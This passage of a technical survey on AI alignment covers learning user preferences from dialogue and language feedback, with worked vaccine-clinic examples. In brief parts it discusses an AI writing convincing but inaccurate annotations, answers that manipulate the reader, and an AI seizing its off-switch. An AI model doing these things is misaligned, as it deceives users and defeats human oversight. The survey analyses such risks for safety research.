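where vial v has lost its potency and vial v′ has not. With the values from the first section, the top of the fraction is 0 − (−c) = c and the bottom is 1 − 0 = 1. The formal question also specifies that both vials expire in a year and that a patient is waiting for each. "Has lost its potency" abbreviates a longer statement, that the vial would fail the laboratory's test if the laboratory ran it now.

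The assistant starts with the annotation from the first section, "How many good doses would you throw away to avoid injecting one useless one?" The nurse rejects it because it doesn't mention expiry dates. The assistant then writes a longer version: "Ten patients are waiting, and you have a good dose for each. An eleventh patient is about to get a vial that looks normal but has lost its potency, and will go home thinking they are protected. How many of the ten would you turn away to prevent that injection?" The nurse accepts this version and answers "one".

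Accepting the first version would have been a mistake, because a nurse who pictured doses that expire tomorrow might have answered "forty". If a box has a 5% chance of having frozen and c is 1, giving it out is worth 9 points and testing a vial is worth 8.55. An assistant that believed c was 40 would test every such box and lose 0.45 points each time.

The annotation therefore has to explain the question and convince the user that the explanation is accurate. The user can accept, reject or grade the explanation. If it is accurate and they know the answer, they then answer the question. The assistant learns how the user uses words from a rejection, and about the user's knowledge or values from an answer.

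### Building a shared vocabulary

The second annotation takes 50 words for a fairly simple question. For more complicated questions, the AI and the user have to build a shared language. The AI defines a concept in F and explains it in N. Once the user has accepted the explanation, both can use the concept to define further ones. In the clinic, "frozen" and "potent" could come first, then "usable", then "wasted dose", and eventually "fair way to share out a shortage".

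The AI can also define a concept by examples. Kosoy allows this if the AI generalises from them using a fairly restricted class of rules, such as one that excludes rules containing agents. This restriction might also exclude the human simulator from the previous section, since that reporter contains a model of a person's reasoning.

The shared language gives the assistant another way to choose between the two readings of "usable". Because M includes the user, "vial v is potent" and "the nurse believes that vial v is potent" are different sentences in F. The assistant can describe a box that froze while a misplaced probe showed 5 °C, add that nobody will ever find out, and ask whether the box is usable. The nurse says no, which settles the matter even if there is no past case in which the nurse judged a box correctly and contrary to the log.

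The question only helps if the assistant's explanation of "potent" is accurate. An AI that learns to write annotations users accept may write ones that are convincing but wrong. Annotations could then have the same problem that Christiano and colleagues described for reporters. Kosoy sees strong connections between designing the annotations and research on transparency, which tries to make an AI's internal workings understandable. Kosoy also proposes limiting how hard the AI searches for questions (*quantilization*) and having the AI argue against its own annotation (*debate*). A later section covers both.

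Mistakes in early definitions carry over into later ones. If each accepted definition has a 98% chance of being accurate, and errors are independent, then for a concept that depends on twenty definitions, the chance that all twenty are accurate is about 67%. The assistant would have to recheck old definitions against new cases.

### Questions from the user

The user can also ask the AI questions, which helps them answer its questions and follow its plans. The user asks in ordinary language, and the AI translates the question into F. It then gives one argument that the translation is right and one that it is wrong. The user accepts the translation or asks for another. Once they accept one, the AI answers the question as well as it can, though some answers would require a formal proof that it may fail to find.

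For example, the nurse asks, "Will we run out of measles vaccine if I throw out box 12?" The assistant could translate "run out" as having no vials left, or as having fewer vials than appointments. The two translations give different answers if the clinic would have three vials left on a day with eight appointments. The nurse can pick the second translation before relying on the answer.

Kosoy worries that a detailed answer to a question about possible futures could describe material that manipulates whoever reads it, even though the user only wanted a forecast. One precaution is to keep answers short. Another is to design the AI's prior so that the AI recognises the danger and can then refuse or leave out part of the answer and warn the user.

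### Missing answers and contradictions

Kosoy wants the protocol to work with users who are not especially good at answering questions. Some will leave questions unanswered. One can either assume that the answerable questions are enough for the subjective regret bound, or accept a weaker bound in which the comparison agent knows only the answers the user could have given. The weaker bound doesn't penalize an assistant for failing to use knowledge that the user could never have put into words.

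Users will also contradict themselves, and the assistant should explain the contradiction and ask the user to resolve it. Suppose the nurse says that c is 5 but would also give out an untested box with a 31% chance of having frozen. The assistant can point out that if c is 5, giving out the box would lose more than 8 points on average, while a test would gain about 6. The nurse may then decide that c is much lower, or that they hadn't really pictured a 31% risk. When users change their minds, later answers replace earlier ones. A later section discusses the problems this raises.

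If the user's answers follow a pattern, the AI can predict some of them instead of asking. For example, a nurse who gave the value c for the measles and mumps vaccines probably has a similar value for the rubella vaccine.

The AI also has to act in the physical world while it is still learning. It starts with a fairly safe baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it as it learns which other actions are safe. It can learn this from answers or from its own observations, so it has to balance asking and exploring.

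### Committing to an answer

Some decisions can't wait until the user is sure. Kosoy's *commitment mechanism* has the AI ask for a committed answer only shortly before it must take an irreversible step that depends on that answer, so the user gets as much time to think as the situation allows. The AI also describes the *Pareto frontier* for the possible answers, meaning the outcomes that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

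For example, suppose the power fails and the clinic has one portable cold box that holds either 40 doses of measles vaccine or 60 doses of hepatitis B vaccine. The refrigerator will stay cold until six o'clock. At noon, the assistant tells the nurse about the upcoming choice. Shortly before six, it explains that saving the measles vaccine is better if a measles dose is worth more than 1.5 hepatitis B doses. It then asks for a decision, and the nurse chooses the measles vaccine.

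The nurse can still reconsider at seven, when the hepatitis B vaccine is already warm. The AI can no longer guarantee the best overall result, but Kosoy requires it to be *subgame perfect*, meaning it must do as well as possible from the current situation onwards. Here it might order replacement vaccine at once.

In a later version of the theory, Kosoy drops the separate mechanism. The AI instead uses the user's current beliefs about how much better their future beliefs will be. Suppose the nurse thinks they have a 70% chance of choosing correctly now and a 90% chance after another hour. If waiting would spoil a tenth of the vaccine, the expected share saved is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is more than the 70% expected from deciding now, so the assistant should wait. If waiting would spoil 30%, the expected share saved falls to 63%, and the assistant should ask for a decision now.

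### What would happen if the AI acted differently

To answer questions about the AI's options, the user needs beliefs about what would happen if the AI took each one. It isn't obvious what these beliefs mean, especially when other people predict the AI's behaviour. Suppose c is 1, and a supplier reads the assistant's rules before packing each box. The nurse believes that the supplier packs carefully for clinics that test a vial from every box, but that half the boxes freeze on the way to clinics that never test.

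Always testing is then worth 9 points a box. Never testing is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.5), or 0 points. But an assistant that treats the supplier's behaviour as fixed could reason that a carefully packed box has already arrived, so it should skip the test and earn 10 points. If it always reasons this way, the supplier will read that in its rules and pack badly.

Kosoy's solution treats the choice of the AI's policy as an action of the user's, as if the user were programming the AI. The AI's actions and observations are then part of the outcome. The user's beliefs become a function

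$$\sigma:\Pi\to\Delta\left((A\times O)^\omega\right)$$

which gives, for every policy in Π, a probability distribution over the endless sequence of actions A and observations O that would follow.

The AI has to turn σ into a model it can use to make decisions. Kosoy does this with an *incomplete model*, which makes predictions about some things and none about others. For example, a model might predict that every odd bit in an infinite sequence is zero but predict nothing about the even bits (Kosoy, quoted in Steven Byrnes, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*). When the AI makes a decision, it assumes that an imaginary opponent called Murphy will fill the gaps in whatever way is worst for the AI.

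The translation works as follows for an AI that doesn't randomise:

1. Murphy guesses the AI's entire policy.
2. The environment behaves as the user expects it to under the guessed policy.
3. If the AI ever departs from the guess, it enters "Nirvana", an imaginary state with the maximum reward for ever.

A wrong guess would help the AI, so Murphy guesses correctly. In the model, the supplier therefore packs badly if the assistant plans never to test, and well if it plans to test every box. The assistant compares 0 for never testing with 9 for testing every box, and tests, as the nurse would want. An AI that randomises needs a more complicated construction with several models and statistical tests.

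The AI also adopts the user's view of when the choice of policy takes effect. One can either explain this meaning to the user or let F refer to the user's own "what if" beliefs and leave the translation to the AI. One reader objected that Nirvana is an inelegant trick, like a proof by contradiction where a direct proof should exist. Kosoy was also unsure about it, but did not think it was that bad and was open to a solution without it.

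### Using computations the user can't run

Kosoy lets the user's beliefs refer to computations, so an AI that is optimal by the user's knowledge can still use models more detailed than the user can work with. For example, the nurse may trust the refrigerator manufacturer's heat-flow program without being able to run it in their head. The assistant can run the program, find that the vials beside the vent reached −2 °C, and act on this result without departing from the nurse's beliefs.

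Kosoy first called the framework for this *Turing reinforcement learning* and later renamed it *metacognitive agents*. Such an agent can run programs and observe their output, in addition to taking ordinary actions and receiving ordinary observations. It learns about computations much as it learns about the world, and its beliefs about the two can depend on each other. The framework assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, though Kosoy notes that some programs might cause such harm, for instance by exploiting a hardware flaw. In a later addition to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the framework increasingly important but says that an in-depth analysis is still pending.

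The user still has to know which computations to trust. If the nurse has no opinion on whether the heat-flow program is accurate, the assistant first has to ask about evidence that would support the program, or compare its predictions with thermometer readings.

### Too many parts?

One reader complained that the design has a great many parts and might benefit from a proof that it is the answer to a single formal question. Kosoy wasn't sure that such a proof is possible. Alignment involves many aspects of the world, and a theory that reduced them to a simple core might also have to explain human civilisation to some extent. But most of the parts do follow from particular assumptions, mainly about the user:

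| Part of the design | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | The user is an agent that communicates through language |
| Translation between F and N | The AI doesn't know the user's way of communicating in advance |
| Quantilization, debate and censored answers | A small fraction of inputs can manipulate the user |
| Resolving contradictions and asking for commitments | Users have limited access to their own knowledge and values |
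| Baseline policy | The environment is not entirely secure |

Kosoy finds it plausible that only agents with language have values definite enough to extend to situations they haven't faced. The table gives the reason for each part, but it doesn't show that the parts work together.

Byrnes raises a broader doubt about Kosoy's method of proving that an AI performs well and inferring that it is safe. For example, an AI with low regret shouldn't seize its own off-switch, because doing so would score badly. Byrnes suspects this skips the hard part, because if powerful learning systems tend to develop their own goals, nobody will be able to prove a regret bound for them without first dealing with that tendency directly. Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography, where a proof can rule out every attack within its assumptions without listing the attacks. He agrees that such proofs for AI will take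 a lot of hard work.

### What exists so far

Dialogic reinforcement learning is a sketch, with no regret bound for the whole protocol and no working system. As a first step towards a theory, Kosoy posed a simplified game of queries and actions, which the next section discusses. The proved results are for related problems. They include Kosoy's regret bound for instrumental rewards and a bound for delegative reinforcement learning that allows for irreversible mistakes, neither of which involves annotations. According to Byrnes's summary, the proof of the second bound assumes that the person to whom the AI delegates avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action.

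Kosoy once called dialogic reinforcement learning the most promising alignment scheme. The abstract of an August 2020 talk at the *AI Safety Discussion Days* calls it a "draft proposal for an end-to-end solution". In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a simpler scheme based on the *Hippocratic principle*, which requires that an AI not make things worse than the user would alone, judged by the user's beliefs. In this scheme, the user only reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail over various periods, and the AI either acts or lets the user act.

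By 2023, Kosoy's end-to-end proposal was a different protocol, *Physicalist Superimitation*, since renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would identify the user as a computation in the world, infer the user's values from that computation without formal questions or annotations, and pursue them more effectively than the user can. It would infer values only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, which removes an incentive to change the user. Kosoy describes this proposal as speculative and informal too.

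The aim has changed less than the protocol. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an aligned AI as one that approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. This definition is close to the subjective regret bound. Kosoy expects the underlying theory to help analyse several alignment protocols. The papers Kosoy announced in 2025 are about that theory and include one on online learning and one on decisions with incomplete models.

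### Can people check the explanation?

Dialogic reinforcement learning depends on users noticing when an annotation doesn't match its formal question. Programmers face a related problem, called *intent formalization*, when a language model turns their natural-language description of a program into code or a formal specification.

People can be poor at judging formal statements. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45%. They did better on valid rules than on invalid ones because they tended to judge rules valid. Those with training in formal methods were often overconfident.

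The same tendency would make the user's verdict on an annotation weaker evidence of its accuracy. Suppose 80% of annotations are accurate, and the nurse accepts 90% of the accurate ones and 60% of the inaccurate ones. An acceptance then raises the probability that an annotation is accurate from 80% to only about 86% (0.72/(0.72 + 0.12)). If the nurse accepted just 20% of the inaccurate ones, the probability would rise to about 95%.

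Concrete cases may be easier to check. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that has a language model write several candidate programs and some tests. It shows the user a test, such as an input with its expected output, and asks whether it matches what they want. It then discards or downgrades programs that conflict with the user's answer. In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge the generated code correctly and reported less mental effort.

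The researchers also tested the method on two sets of Python problems with four language models and a simulated user. The share of problems where the first program was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. The simulated user always gave the right answer, so real users would probably gain less.

An annotation could include cases in the same way. To check c, the assistant might add, "This means you would rather give out a box with a 5% chance of having frozen than use up a vial to test it." A nurse who disagrees would know that something is wrong with the question or the answer. But a nurse may have no settled view on a 5% risk, whereas programmers usually know what output they want from a given input. The assistant must also choose cases that would expose a mistake. For "usable", the annotation would need a box that froze while its log looked normal.

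## How much feedback learning requires

Every annotation and test case takes some of the nurse's time, so it matters how many the assistant needs. Researchers have studied this in several formal settings where the learner never sees a numerical reward. The number needed depends heavily on what each setting assumes about the user.

### A game of questions and actions

In Kosoy's simplified version of dialogic reinforcement learning, the agent has a set A of actions, a set Q of formal queries and a set N of annotations. In each round it either takes an action, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game, or asks an annotated query. A query can turn out in three ways:

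- Good: the user answers with a number.
- Bad: the user gives no answer, and the game continues.
- Ugly: the game ends with zero reward. This could represent an annotation that manipulates the user.

A *world* fixes the reward of every action and the outcome of every annotated query:

$$W=[0,1]^{A}\times\{g,b,u\}^{Q\times N}$$

A hypothesis is a probability distribution over worlds. One hypothesis, h*, describes the user's beliefs, but the agent has only a prior over which hypothesis is h*. Each query q stands for a quantity σ(q) that depends on the world, such as the reward of some action, and a good query returns the value the user expects, E_{h*}[σ(q)]. The agent's goal is again to do nearly as well as possible, judged by the user's beliefs, while asking few questions.

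Suppose the assistant must either give out a box or discard it. By the nurse's beliefs one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the assistant thinks each case equally likely. A single query would settle which is which. Acting at once is worth 1/2. If the nurse answers the query with probability g and leaves it unanswered with probability b, and it loses the game with probability u, then asking is worth

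$$g\cdot1+b\cdot\tfrac12+u\cdot0=g+\tfrac b2$$

With g = 0.6, b = 0.3 and u = 0.1, asking is worth 0.75. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, asking is better than acting at once exactly when an answer (g) is more likely than a disaster (u). In that case, the assistant should ask even if the nurse ignores most questions.

After an unanswered query, the assistant can try a different annotation. If each new annotation independently has the same probabilities, two attempts are worth 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.825 and three are worth about 0.848. With more attempts, the value approaches g/(g + u), or 0.857. Most of the benefit comes from the first question, and rephrasing cannot recover the last seventh of the reward, which would require safer annotations.

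Kosoy asks for assumptions about the game that give non-trivial bounds on both the lost reward and the number of queries, and for proofs that no algorithm can beat some limit. The first bounds could depend on the sizes of the sets. Later ones could use a finer measure similar to the VC dimension, which describes how rich a class of rules is. No bounds for the game appear to have been published yet.

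### Comments that rule out hypotheses

In Kosoy's game the agent decides what to ask. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study an agent that acts and then receives a comment on what it did. Each action also has a reward, which the agent never sees. A hypothesis here is a text, such as a description of the user's tastes, that determines both the rewards and the comments. The true hypothesis must be among the candidates, and the theory makes three further assumptions:

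1. The agent can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
2. The agent has a *verifier* that checks comments against hypotheses. It gives a loss ℓ(a, o, η) of 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with comment o on action a, and a loss of up to 1 if it is not.
3. Comments are *unbiased*, meaning that for every action, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss than the true one.

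A verifier is easier to build than a speaker model because it doesn't have to predict how often the nurse would say something, but it may learn less. For example, a verifier that only checks for contradictions would learn nothing about c from "Don't throw that box out".

How long learning takes depends on how much the comments on some actions reveal about the rewards of others. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*. An action a is dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

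$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb E_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Bigr)\le\epsilon^2\;\Longrightarrow\;|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$$

Here f_{η′}(aᵢ) is the distribution of comments on aᵢ if η′ is true, and ℓ^min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on those comments. An action a depends on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that are barely distinguished by comments on those actions also nearly agree about the reward of a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it, at some tolerance of ε or more.

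The main example is a mathematical solution with L steps and S options per step, which earns a reward only if every step is right. In a clinic version, the assistant has to learn a five-step procedure for power cuts, with ten options per step. The last column shows the most failures a systematic learner could have before it gets the procedure right.

| What the nurse says after a failure | Order of the dimension | Most failures |
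|---|---|---|
| Only that the procedure is wrong | S^L | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 45 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The whole correct procedure | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows the information a numerical reward would give. When feedback identifies the first mistake, the assistant can solve one step at a time, so the number of failures grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

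Xu and colleagues prove that, measured by this dimension, language is never harder to learn from than reward if every difference in reward also shows up in the verifier's loss. The dimension is infinite when comments are random text, but it can also be infinite when learning is easy. If a nurse always names the best action and says nothing about the others, the assistant knows which action to take but not the rewards of the others. The dimension therefore doesn't set a minimum on the feedback required.

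### The HELiX algorithm

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments almost as well as the best one. If some action is optimal under all of these hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it. Over T rounds, its total regret is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\sqrt{d}$$

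ignoring logarithmic factors in T, where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The bound on average regret per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss is a squared error in predicting the reward, the exponent improves to 1/2 and halving takes four times as many.

More comments don't correct a systematic error. If the verifier's average loss for the true hypothesis can exceed the minimum by Δ, the bound grows by a term of order √Δ in every round. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on matching users with language models, gives a different bound, in which each unit of informative language removes a unit of regret and each unit of misleading language adds at most one. Under this bound, a single misleading comment does limited damage, but the damage accumulates if misleading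 comments continue.

HELiX also explores by optimism, so it can fail in the earlier example with two coins and a button. Taking a coin produces no useful feedback, so the transfer eluder dimension is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed several hypotheses, each with an action, and scored every action under every hypothesis. This earned more reward than proposing one hypothesis and acting on it, but used about four times as many tokens. The researchers also checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at 96% of steps. In both games, a program reported hits, misses and the state of the board. This feedback was never vague or mistaken, so the experiment is a better test of exploration than of learning from people's comments.

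### Testing a requirement before adopting it

A system can misread a comment even when the comment names exactly what the user wants. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) consider users with a fixed set of requirements, such as wanting a comedy from the 1990s. Their algorithm, TRACE, tests each requirement it extracts from a comment by making several recommendations that satisfy it. TRACE adopts the requirement only if no comment contradicts it.

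If comments show only that a proposal is wrong, the number of proposals TRACE must test grows with the number of candidate requirements. If an informative comment also reveals a missing requirement with probability at least p, the number grows as K/p, where K is the number of true requirements. With 60 candidates, three true requirements and p = 1/2, these figures are 60 and 6, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The K/p bound requires that the extractor never name a false requirement and that every false candidate rule out all of the best options, so that no mistake is harmless.

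In a simulated movie-recommendation task, TRACE's final recommendation succeeded 73% of the time when the user could judge at most 20 recommendations, and 86% with 60. The best prompting methods reached 42% and 48%. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with false ones, TRACE's success rate fell from 90% in its standard configuration to 60%. The success rate of a method that immediately adopted requirements fell from 23% to 8%.

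This robustness depends on detecting contradictions reliably. In a version of TRACE that used only contradictions, replacing a rule-based detector with a language model cut the share of runs with at least one successful recommendation from 57% to 21%.

### Reactions with no agreed meaning

All of these methods assume that the system can interpret the user's words at least roughly. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) drop even that assumption in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. Their learner sees a situation, acts, and receives a reaction, which could be a gesture, a brain signal or a phrase with a private meaning. The action has a hidden reward r of 0 or 1. The learner has to find both a good policy and a *decoder* ψ that estimates the reward from each reaction, at the same time.

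The key assumption is *conditional independence*: once the reward is fixed, the reaction doesn't depend on the situation or the action. Let V(π) be the true success rate of policy π, let V(π, ψ) be its average decoded reward, and let π₀ be a policy that acts at random. Independence then gives

$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_0,\psi)=\bigl[V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)\bigr]\,\bigl[\mathbb E(\psi\mid r=1)-\mathbb E(\psi\mid r=0)\bigr]$$

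The learner chooses π and ψ together to maximize the left side. The last factor is the same for every policy, so if it is positive, a policy with more decoded reward really is better.

Suppose the assistant can respond to each morning's temperature log in ten ways, and only one is right. The nurse writes "right then" after 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones. Random responses get the phrase 27% of the time and perfect ones 90%, a gap of 63 points. If the assistant instead treated the phrase's absence as approval and gave only wrong responses, the share without the phrase would rise from 73% to 80%, a gap of 7 points. Because the first gap is larger, the assistant correctly takes "right then" as approval.

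If there were only two possible responses, both gaps would be 35 points, and no amount of data would distinguish the correct explanation from the reversed one. Xie and colleagues therefore also assume that random actions usually fail. This rules out the reversed explanation, so it functions as a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Without independence, the method can learn the wrong goal. Suppose one of the nine wrong responses is to send the nurse a long report, and the nurse politely adds "thanks" to the reply each time. Acting at random gets a "thanks" 10% of the time, and always sending the report gets it every time. This 90-point gap is larger than the 63-point gap for "right then", so the assistant would send the report every morning.

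Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. After a correct answer the learner saw a picture of a 1, and after a wrong answer a picture of a 0, with no indication of what either meant. It identified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the reward. Sorting the reactions into groups is enough in this task but not in general. They constructed ten tasks in which random play produces the same mix of reactions but a different reaction means success in each, so any method that uses only the reactions must fail on at least one of them.

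*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) weakens the independence assumption by letting reactions depend on the action as well as the reward, but not on the situation. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original assumption and trains the decoder to enforce it.

Another version, IGL-P, lets different users express themselves differently. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) explains it with a dog that wags its tail when happy and a cat that wags its tail when angry. It also notes that if the dog rarely shakes with fear, a learner with only two reward values may mistake the shaking for rare approval and try to cause more of it. IGL-P adds a third value for strong dislike and uses some labelled examples to tell the two extremes apart.

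*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation that the user judges at the end. The user's reaction may depend on the context, the final state and the reward, but not on the earlier steps or the last action. The designer must also supply the value of any final state in which every action is equally good, such as a conversation stuck at "I don't know", because reactions can't reveal that value.

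### Descriptions of what the agent did

A user can teach an agent without judging its attempts. In ILIAD, a protocol from *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* by Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), the agent attempts a request and then receives a description of what it did. If the nurse asks the assistant to move the measles vaccine to the lower shelf and it moves the hepatitis B vaccine instead, the nurse says, "You moved the hepatitis B vaccine to the lower shelf." Although the assistant failed at the original request, it stores what it did as an example of how to move the hepatitis B vaccine to the lower shelf.

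The agent has to try things whose descriptions resemble the requests it will receive. ADEL, an algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues, starts with varied but plausible behaviour and gradually shifts to its own best attempts. With simulated teachers, it learned more efficiently than reinforcement learning in a navigation task and a word-editing task. It came close to the success rates of imitation learning but needed about five to nine times as many episodes, although the teacher never had to demonstrate a correct solution. The researchers proved that a version of ADEL converges for one-step tasks, but did not establish how many descriptions it needs.

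Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, studied how much feedback learning requires in a closely related setting. With K possible responses and T rounds, every algorithm has expected regret of at least order √(KT) in some environment. The number of rounds needed for a given average regret therefore grows in proportion to K, which is impractical if a response is a long sequence of movements, because there are too many possible sequences. Their algorithm avoids the dependence on K if the probability of each description depends on a small number of features of the response that the agent already knows how to compute.

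The assistant learns what words mean from descriptions, but not what the nurse values. "You discarded box 12" means the same thing whether c is 0.1 or 5. The method works when the request already expresses what the user wants.

### Which assumptions fit real users

The last column below shows the multiple of rounds needed to halve the guaranteed upper bound on average regret, ignoring logarithms. Actual learning may be faster.

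| Setting | What the user must do | Rounds to halve the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated queries | Answer often enough, with little risk from asking | No bound |
| Language feedback (HELiX) | Make comments that fit the truth best on average | 16 times |
| Interaction-grounded learning, original | React only to success or failure, in tasks where random actions usually fail | 8 times |
| Interaction-grounded learning, several steps | React consistently given the context, final state and reward | 16 times |
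| Activity descriptions (ILIAD) | Describe behaviour in the words they would use to request it | No bound |

The requirement that comments be unbiased is the most realistic of these conditions, since it allows for random errors. In the mushroom experiment described earlier, people almost always told the truth. But a nurse who trusts a flat temperature log makes the same mistake every time, so the nurse's comments will fit the wrong hypothesis better than the true one.

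Strict independence is much less plausible. A nurse probably reacts more strongly to a ruined box than to a late order, and more curtly on a busy day. The personalised versions allow for some of this, but then the assistant needs enough reactions in each kind of situation. Describing behaviour in the language of requests also works better for successes and harmless mistakes than for bad failures, because nobody would request what a natural description like "You let the back shelf freeze" describes.

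In many settings, random actions usually fail, but the original interaction-grounded algorithm has to take random actions to exploit this, which would ruin a lot of vaccine. The bounds for HELiX and for interaction-grounded learning also assume that each round or episode starts fresh, so they don't cover irreversible mistakes such as throwing away the last supply of a vaccine. Kosoy's game includes an irreversible mistake, but only one that results from asking a question.

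Even when the assumptions hold, one user may not provide enough feedback. TRACE reached its 86% success rate with up to 60 judged recommendations. A nurse who comments once a week would need more than a year to judge 60. When TRACE tested each proposal with a single recommendation, it succeeded 65% of the time after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback.

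## Learning preferences in conversation with language models

An assistant built on a language model could interview the nurse for a few minutes and keep the transcript, instead of waiting for occasional comments. It could also use a transcript directly as the reward function, or learn from remarks the nurse makes anyway while working.

### Interviews

Prompting alone may be enough to get a language model to interview people about their preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, told GPT-4 the topic and had it question people for five minutes. Depending on the version, GPT-4 made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. It then read the transcript and predicted how the person would judge new cases. The topics were which articles people wanted to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf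 of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The study had 388 participants, including those who tested other methods.

The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three areas, though for email addresses only the made-up examples gave a significant gain. In six of ten comparisons, the interviews also worked better than a paragraph that participants wrote about their own preferences. Participants found them no more demanding than writing. A concrete example can remind someone of a case they had forgotten. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

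Because participants judged the new cases themselves, the study measured success against real preferences. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. This worked well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question, which is a reason to be cautious about later studies that use only simulated users. The system stores only the transcript. It gives a probability for each prediction but doesn't use these probabilities to choose its questions. Participants could read everything they had to judge, so there was no hidden state.

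### How to choose one question

A common rule is to ask the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the one that will reduce uncertainty the most on average. This gain is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers provides one bit. The alternative is to ask the question with the highest *value of information*, the one whose answer will most improve the action that follows.

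These rules can conflict. Suppose there is again a 31% chance that the box of ten vials froze, and c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5. Without more information, the assistant should test a vial, for an expected reward of 6.2. Suppose also that the nurse was in the clinic overnight and knows whether the vials froze.

| Question | Information gain | Expected reward after the answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
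| Is c 0.1 or 5? | 1 bit | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Did the box freeze? | 0.89 bits | 6.9 | 0.7 |

If the assistant learns c, it will give out the box when c is 0.1, scoring 6.6 points, and test a vial when c is 5, scoring 6.2. If it learns whether the box froze, it will give out ten good doses 69% of the time and discard the box otherwise. The question about c gives more information, but the question about freezing is worth more than three times as many points. If each question takes 0.3 points' worth of the nurse's time, only the question about freezing is worth asking.

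Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this idea in a system called REVOIR. Let θ be what the user wants, y the user's answer, G(a, θ) the reward of action a, and C the cost of asking and answering. If the conversation ends once the assistant acts, it should ask when

$$\mathbb E_y\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb E[G(a,\theta)\mid y]\Bigr]-C\;>\;\max_a\mathbb E[G(a,\theta)]$$

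REVOIR estimates both sides with a language model:

1. The model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It proposes several questions and simulates how users with the hypothesised wants would answer them.
3. For each simulated answer, it revises the scores, chooses an action and estimates that action's reward.
4. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

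The system therefore represents its uncertainty explicitly, as a short list of weighted sentences. The weights come from the language model's judgement of consistency, which replaces the Bayesian speaker model from the earlier section. REVOIR could ask the nurse about c but could not evaluate the question about freezing, because in its formal model the assistant sees the state of the world and only the user's intent is hidden.

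An assistant may have less need to ask before acting if the user can correct it afterwards. If the nurse can cancel a stock order with one message, placing the order may reveal as much about what the nurse wants as asking first. A dose can't be taken back once a patient has received it, so the assistant has to ask beforehand. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, letting users correct answers reduced the total clarification needed only for REVOIR and increased it for the other methods.

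A version of REVOIR that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality when corrections weren't possible, but it asked more questions. Having a model think for longer didn't help much. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked hardly any questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning for its answer.

In the other test, an agent prepared meals for users with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without those examples, it satisfied 49.5%, roughly the same as a system that always asked, with about an eleventh of the questions.

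All of these users were language models. Human annotators checked the simulated users in the factual test and agreed with them about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That is decent evidence that the simulation is plausible, but the annotators weren't judging whether REVOIR had correctly inferred their own preferences. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useless by itself but makes the next one decisive.

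### Learning to ask

A model can also learn from experience which questions lead to good outcomes. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, start with a set of recorded conversations, each with a score r for the whole conversation. Their method, Refit, trains the model to maximise

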